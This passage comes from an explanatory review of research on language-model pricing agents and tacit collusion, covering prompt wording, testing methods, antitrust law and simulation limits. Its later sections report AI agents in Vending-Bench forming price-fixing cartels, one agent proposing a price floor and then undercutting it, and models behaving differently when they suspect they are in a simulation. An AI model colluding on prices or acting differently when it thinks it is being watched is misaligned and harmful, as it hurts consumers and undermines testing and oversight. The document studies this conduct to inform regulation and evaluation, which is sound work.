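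The design also gave the agents an advantage that independent rivals would not have. One model read both firms' records and wrote the same guidance for both to raise their combined profit. This is more like a consultant advising two competitors than two firms each improving their own prompts. A stricter test would give each firm its own rewriting model, which would see only that firm's records and try to raise only that firm's profit.

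Even so, the experiment exposes a weakness in rules about what people may write. A firm could ask software to improve a prompt for profit and end up with instructions that keep a high price stable, which no employee wrote. Rewriting might also remove an instruction against collusion. In Keppo and colleagues' market, such an instruction cost patient firms about 90 percent of their profit, so rewriting for profit would strongly favor weakening or removing it. Researchers could test this by starting with such an instruction and checking whether it remains after several rewritings.

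### Disclosure, testing and new guidelines

Jain and Kiran propose three measures for the use of language models in pricing. Firms would disclose their prompts, whether their agents have access to competitors' information, and whether those agents operate independently or alongside other agents. Firms would also simulate each agent's behaviour under different prompt wordings before using it. US competition authorities would update their guidance to explain when similar prompts create legal risk and to protect firms that make decisions independently.

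A regulator would learn little about likely prices by reading disclosed prompts. Fish and colleagues stress that their instructions, including those in P1, never suggest retaliating against a low price or avoiding price wars. They see the strong effect of harmless-looking wording as a challenge for regulating prompts.

The same prompt can also lead to different results in different models. P2 led to prices above the Nash level with GPT-4 and slightly below it with DeepSeek-V3.1. A useful disclosure would therefore have to name the model and describe the agent's inputs, including any notes it carries from round to round. The firm would need to update the disclosure whenever it changed the model or let software rewrite the prompt.

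Public disclosure could even make coordination easier, because each firm would learn how its rivals' agents approach pricing. Fish and colleagues quote advice from the law firm Winston & Strawn that companies should not publish information about their pricing tools, since regulators or plaintiffs could interpret it as communication with competitors. Confidential disclosure to a regulator would avoid this problem. It would also preserve a record of the firm's instructions to its agent, which could help in an investigation even if the instructions alone don't predict prices.

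The evidence supports simulation testing more strongly, since researchers discovered the effects of wording only by running the agents. But an agent's prices depend partly on its rival's prompt, so a firm would have to decide which rivals to simulate. A prompt could pass a test against one kind of rival and still lead to high prices against another.

A few runs would not be enough either. In Lee and Park's three-firm market, GPT-5's collusion index varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.45. With that much variation, a tester would need about 80 runs per prompt for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, or about 14 for a difference of 0.5. These tests need not be too expensive. Garra spent roughly $100 on his whole project, which included 84 runs with DeepSeek-V3.1.

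Testing also creates an incentive problem, because a firm that simulates several wordings learns which one earns the most and could choose it. Tian's procedure does much the same thing automatically. A testing rule would therefore need a standard for prompts, such as a maximum price relative to a known benchmark in several simulated markets. An outside body would have to choose the markets or repeat the tests, because otherwise a firm could report only the favourable results.

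New guidelines based on how similar two firms' prompts are would miss the main problem. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents that share prompt P2 usually compete, while two that share P1 usually price above the Nash level. Patient and myopic DeepSeek-R1 agents, whose prompts give them different discount factors, still ended with prices 10 percent above the Nash level. Similar prompts could still matter as evidence that rivals copied from each other or used the same supplier.

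Protection for what Jain and Kiran call "truly independent decision-making" would be just as hard to define. In most of these experiments, each agent makes its own decision and receives no message from its rival, so a rule that protected every such agent would also protect the tacit coordination that Jain and Kiran want to prevent.

### What competition law covers

Tacit coordination falls largely outside the main antitrust prohibitions in both the United States and the European Union. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act applies to contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who alleges only parallel conduct has not stated a claim under Section 1. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. The European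 Court of Justice held in *Wood Pulp* (1993) that parallel conduct proves such a practice only if it has no other plausible explanation.

If two firms write their prompts separately and their agents then reach high prices by observing the market, the firms therefore probably would not break either rule on that basis alone. That would change if the firms had agreed on the wording or exchanged their prompts to align prices.

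Recent US action on pricing algorithms has focused on the information firms share. Jain and Kiran cite a 2024 statement by the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice that hotel companies cannot use algorithms to evade antitrust law. They also describe the department's case against RealPage, whose software allegedly let landlords share sensitive rent data and align their prices. According to Keppo and colleagues, the settlement targets the use of competitors' non-public information in pricing algorithms. A firm that writes its own prompt and gives its agent only public prices does not use such information. A supplier that collected private records from rival firms and used them to improve one prompt for all of them, as in Tian's design, would come much closer to the conduct the settlement targets.

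## What can these experiments not show about real markets?

Before relying on these simulations, a court or regulator would need to know whether the agents coordinated at all, because an agent can also charge a high price by pricing badly. Keppo and colleagues' patient GPT-5-mini agents priced far above the joint-monopoly level, and several small models in Lee and Park's market earned less than they would have at the Nash price. Models that make errors this large could also price between the Nash and joint-monopoly levels by accident, which would look like coordination.

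### Telling coordination from poor pricing

The simplest way to check whether an agent can price competently is to remove its rival. A firm alone in the logit market earns the most at a price of about 1.80, and a competent agent should find that price from its own sales. Fish and colleagues ran this test three times with each of five models. GPT-4 found the price every time and earned about 99 percent of the maximum profit in nearly all of the last 200 rounds. Anthropic's Claude Instant also settled on a steady price in all three runs, but never the right one, so a steady price doesn't prove that an agent has found the best one.

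The pretest has to give the agent the same information as the main experiment. GPT-4 reached the best price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes between rounds, but in only 6 of 12 when Fish and colleagues erased them. Lee and Park's agents keep no notes and see only the latest prices, so a model that passes the pretest in one design might fail it in the other.

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, report the pretest next to a collusion score for two copies of the same model:

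| Model | Single-firm runs that found the best price | Collusion score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 of 3 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 3 of 3 | 0.71 |

They have less confidence in Gemini's score because of its failed run. The score also hides some errors because it is the price version of the collusion index with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. If half the runs end at −0.4 and half at 0.4, the true average is 0, but the adjusted scores average 0.2. Errors symmetric around the Nash price can push the average as high as 0.5, so they could in principle explain the first two scores in the table, but not GPT-4o's.

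Passing the pretest also doesn't show why an agent keeps its price high, because the best price depends on what the rival charges. If the rival charges 1.80, a firm earns the most in that round by charging about 1.61, which brings in 36.4, compared with 32.7 if it also charges 1.80. An agent may pass up this gain because it never found the lower price or because it expects the rival to retaliate.

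Researchers could separate the two cases by pairing the agent with a program that always charges 1.80 and telling the agent that this price is fixed. Undercutting then carries no risk of retaliation and raises profit by 11 percent in every round. If the agent undercuts the program but not another agent, its choice of price depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it also stays at 1.80 against the program, its high price is not evidence of coordination.

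Another check is to force one firm to cut its price. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) applies this to language models in the following way:

1. Let two agents play, and copy the whole market, including both agents, at three points in each run.
2. In the copy, make one firm charge its best reply for that round, or 10 percent less than its own price.
3. Continue both versions for six rounds with the same random seeds, so that chance differs as little as possible between them.
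4. Compare the rival's prices and the cutting firm's profit in the two versions.

The study counts a rival's response to a price cut as punishment if the response is significant and the cut is unprofitable. It also calculates that a rival that only chose its best reply each round would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.43 of the cut. After a cut of 0.10, a drop of 0.03 or 0.04 in the rival's price is therefore ordinary competition. The small open model Mistral-7B followed both price rises and cuts, but by less than a best reply would, so its responses are no sign of punishment. For most models, however, the test covers only six rounds, so it could miss a rival that responds slowly.

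Forced price cuts are better at ruling out punishment than at proving it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe earlier work in which the rival cut its price in response, prices returned to their earlier level, and the first cut was unprofitable, even though the firms' strategies were not reward-and-punishment schemes. A complete test would have to try every possible deviation. Researchers have done that only for markets with two possible prices, whereas a language model can name any price to the cent.

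Asking a model how it would behave cannot replace these experiments. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 in ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude. Its answer was no, but in their experiments, agents based on an earlier version of GPT-4 had priced well above the Nash level.

Keppo and colleagues defend judging agents by outcomes alone. They argue that high prices harm consumers whatever process produces them, and that authorities can't verify how human executives reach a tacit understanding either. This works for measuring harm within a simulation, but it doesn't help much to predict what happens elsewhere. If agents keep prices high because they haven't discovered that undercutting pays, better models or longer runs should bring prices down. If they keep prices high by threatening retaliation, better models might do so more effectively.

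### Separating an idea from its phrasing

The prompts P1 and P2 differ in several phrases. The two-firm comparison also has no run using only the text they share, so it can't show how much P1 raised prices and how much P2 lowered them.

Fish and colleagues' auction experiment isolates the effect of wording better. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item that is worth the same to both, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. In a single auction, both would bid the full value and earn nothing. Both prompts encourage exploration in the same words, but one adds that lower bids mean lower payments and higher profits for the winner, and the other that higher bids are more likely to win. In 12 runs with each prompt, agents earned an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value with the first prompt and 0.6 percent with the second.

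A single clause can therefore matter a great deal. But each clause had only one phrasing, and another way of expressing the same idea might have had a different effect. Jain and Kiran's comparison has both problems, because their two prompts differ in the stated goal and in whether they mention the rival. A factorial design, which combines every version of one element with every version of the other, would separate the two:

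| Stated goal | Rival not mentioned | Rival mentioned neutrally |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize long-run profit | A | B |
| Maximize long-run profit through efficient production | C | D |
| Earn more profit than the rival | not possible | E |

Comparing A with C and B with D shows the effect of efficiency wording, while comparing A with B and C with D shows the effect of mentioning the rival. A prompt can't set the goal of beating a rival without mentioning one, so the fair comparison for that prompt is B. Jain and Kiran in effect compared C with an aggressive version of E.

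Each cell would need many paraphrases. People who don't know the hypothesis could write them, and others could check that every paraphrase keeps the intended goal and adds nothing about the rival. If a cell has m paraphrases with k runs of each, its average price has a variance of

(variance between paraphrases)/m + (variance between runs)/(m · k).

More runs of the same paraphrase reduce only the second term. Suppose prices have a standard deviation of 0.10 between paraphrases and another 0.10 between runs of the same paraphrase. With 21 runs per cell, the uncertainty is then:

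| Paraphrases per cell | Runs of each | Standard error of the difference between two cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.145 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.062 |
| 21 | 1 | 0.044 |

In the first row, two prompts that express the same idea could easily differ by 0.24, which is roughly the gap between P1 and P2 for GPT-4. The 0.10 figure for variation between paraphrases is an assumption, because studies with one or two phrasings of each idea can't estimate it. Measuring it in the five cells would take 105 runs, about a quarter more than Garra's low-cost project.

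This objection applies to general claims, such as the claim that efficiency language speeds up market division. It doesn't weaken the finding that harmless-looking wording can change prices. A firm uses one particular prompt, and its customers pay more if that prompt raises prices, whatever the reason.

### Markets with changing demand and hidden prices

Most of the simulated markets have two or three identical firms, fixed costs and steady demand, and no new firm can enter because prices are high. The simplicity has a purpose. Lee and Park point out that with no hidden shocks and a full record of what each agent saw, it is easier to work out what its prices respond to. Researchers have relaxed some of these conditions:

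| Usual condition | What researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steady demand | Fish and colleagues shifted demand at random each round | Prices above Nash, and higher with P1 (p < 0.001) |
| Equal products | Fish and colleagues gave one firm a better product | Prices above Nash, but weaker evidence of a gap between P1 and P2 (p < 0.10) |
| Same prompt or model | Fish and colleagues mixed prompts, and Keppo and colleagues mixed models | Mixed prompts kept prices above Nash, while results for mixed models varied |
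| Two firms | Keppo and colleagues tested up to five | Three firms priced higher than two, but four and five priced lower |

The demand shifts were mild. They changed sales by about 1 percent at the Nash price and 5 percent at the joint-monopoly price, and each agent still saw its rival's exact price. In many real markets, a firm that loses sales can't tell whether a rival gave secret discounts or customers bought less. Keppo and colleagues include this problem in their theory. If a rival detects a price cut with probability ρ and then returns to the Nash price forever, a firm holds the high price only if its δ is at least

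(profit from cutting − collusive profit) / [profit from cutting − collusive profit + ρ · (collusive profit − Nash profit)].

With the logit market's profits of 41.2, 33.75 and 22.3, a firm needs a δ of at least 0.39 to hold the high price if its rival notices every cut, 0.57 if the rival notices half of them and 0.87 if it notices one in ten. A firm with a δ of 0.95 should hold the high price even if its rival notices only about 4 percent of cuts. Yet Keppo and colleagues' patient agents charged clearly less when one of them couldn't see the other's past prices, even though that agent could still infer a rival's cut from its own lost sales. When information is poor, tacit coordination between these agents may therefore be more fragile than the theory implies.

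In more complicated markets, the agents' competence also becomes a problem again. *EconEvals* tests a single agent that has no rival but faces demand that changes in a regular pattern. The three models in the table above earned 69 to 83 percent of the maximum profit with one product, but only 39 to 59 percent with ten. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. Until an agent can price ten products well on its own, a high price in a market like this is weak evidence of coordination.

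Useful next steps would be to vary costs randomly and to let high prices attract new firms. Prices fell when Garra added a third seller, but that seller did not enter in response to high prices. If agents knew that high prices would bring in a competitor, they might keep prices lower from the start.

### Results that belong to one model

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024 with one version of GPT-4. They warn that later models with similar names, such as GPT-4o, are different models. Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody can repeat experiments that used it. Keppo and colleagues used an open version of DeepSeek-R1 partly because anyone who keeps a copy can rerun the experiment. However, firms may prefer newer commercial models, so a result that others can repeat exactly may not apply to the agents firms use.

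New models may also have been trained on the earlier studies, many of which use the same logit market with the same cost and benchmark prices. A model that recognised this market could repeat a price from those papers or imitate the collusion they describe. Fish and colleagues use currency factors to disguise the numbers in two-thirds of their runs, but the ratios between the numbers stay the same.

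A stronger test would add 1 to both the cost and the quality of each product. Customers' choices depend on quality minus price, and profit depends on price minus cost, so the game stays the same and both benchmark prices rise by 1. If agents rely only on the market data, their collusion index should not change. Describing the same payoffs differently, such as renting out rooms instead of selling a product, would help show whether the familiar description matters.

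### What is known about real use

Firms appear to have begun using generative AI in pricing, but there is hardly any evidence about what happens when such systems compete. Keppo and colleagues mention Anthropic's Project Vend, in which Claude set prices in a small real shop, and Delta's announcement that it uses generative AI to help determine some domestic fares. Fish and colleagues also name Virgin Atlantic. The airline examples don't establish that a language model chooses the final fare, let alone that it reads rivals' prices and writes itself notes as the simulated agents do. Keppo and colleagues consider such systems too recent to have produced enough public data for a field study.

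Small sellers could adopt language models more easily. Fish and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT Store, where users share custom versions of ChatGPT, already offered several chatbots that help with pricing. Competing sellers who picked the same one would be giving their agents the same prompt without knowing it. But in the simulations, the agent's price takes effect immediately in every round, whereas a real seller may treat the chatbot's answer as advice, and many commercial pricing tools let firms set a minimum and a maximum price.

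The closest field evidence concerns other kinds of software. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only if all local competitors had adopted it. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Both findings make tacit coordination among language-model pricing agents in real markets more plausible, but neither study isolates the effect of language models or prompt wording.

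### A simulation in which agents can send messages

Vending-Bench, a simulation built by the AI-testing company Andon Labs, resembles running a business more closely than the pricing games do. A model runs a vending-machine business, which includes negotiating with suppliers. In a competitive version called Arena, several models manage machines at the same location. According to Manthorpe's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the instructions told the model to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in Arena.

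The Andon Labs agents could make an agreement in words, so their coordination was not tacit. Fish and colleagues mention these results to suggest that collusion in real markets could go further than in their own experiment, where agents could communicate only through prices. That is reasonable where rivals' agents can contact each other. But the results don't show that these agents would have reached high prices without messages, and the broad instruction may have encouraged tactics that a normal business prompt would not.

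A later test shows that an agreement may not last. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account in which all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

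If customers buy the cheapest bottle, that cut costs Sol one cent of its 65-cent margin and wins most of its rivals' sales. In the logit market, where customers see the products as different, a firm that cut its price by 0.01 from the joint-monopoly level would sell only about 2.5 percent more. A firm's incentive to break an agreement therefore depends heavily on how similar the products are, and the standard pricing studies rarely vary this similarity.

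Models from the same developer also behaved differently. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to raise prices with a competitor because it was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, tested later, was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

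Some of these models reasoned that they were in a simulation, which makes it harder to predict what they would do for a real firm. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes how a model that thinks no real people are affected can excuse bad behaviour more easily, but may also behave well because it suspects the simulation punishes misconduct. Real use could therefore bring more or less collusion than the simulation.

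Andon Labs' setting could still help researchers study tacit coordination. They could run the same machines with and without email, and with either the "whatever it takes" instruction or a plain profit goal. The runs without email would show whether agents also keep prices high in a business with suppliers, stock and several kinds of product, and whether the wording of the goal affects those prices.
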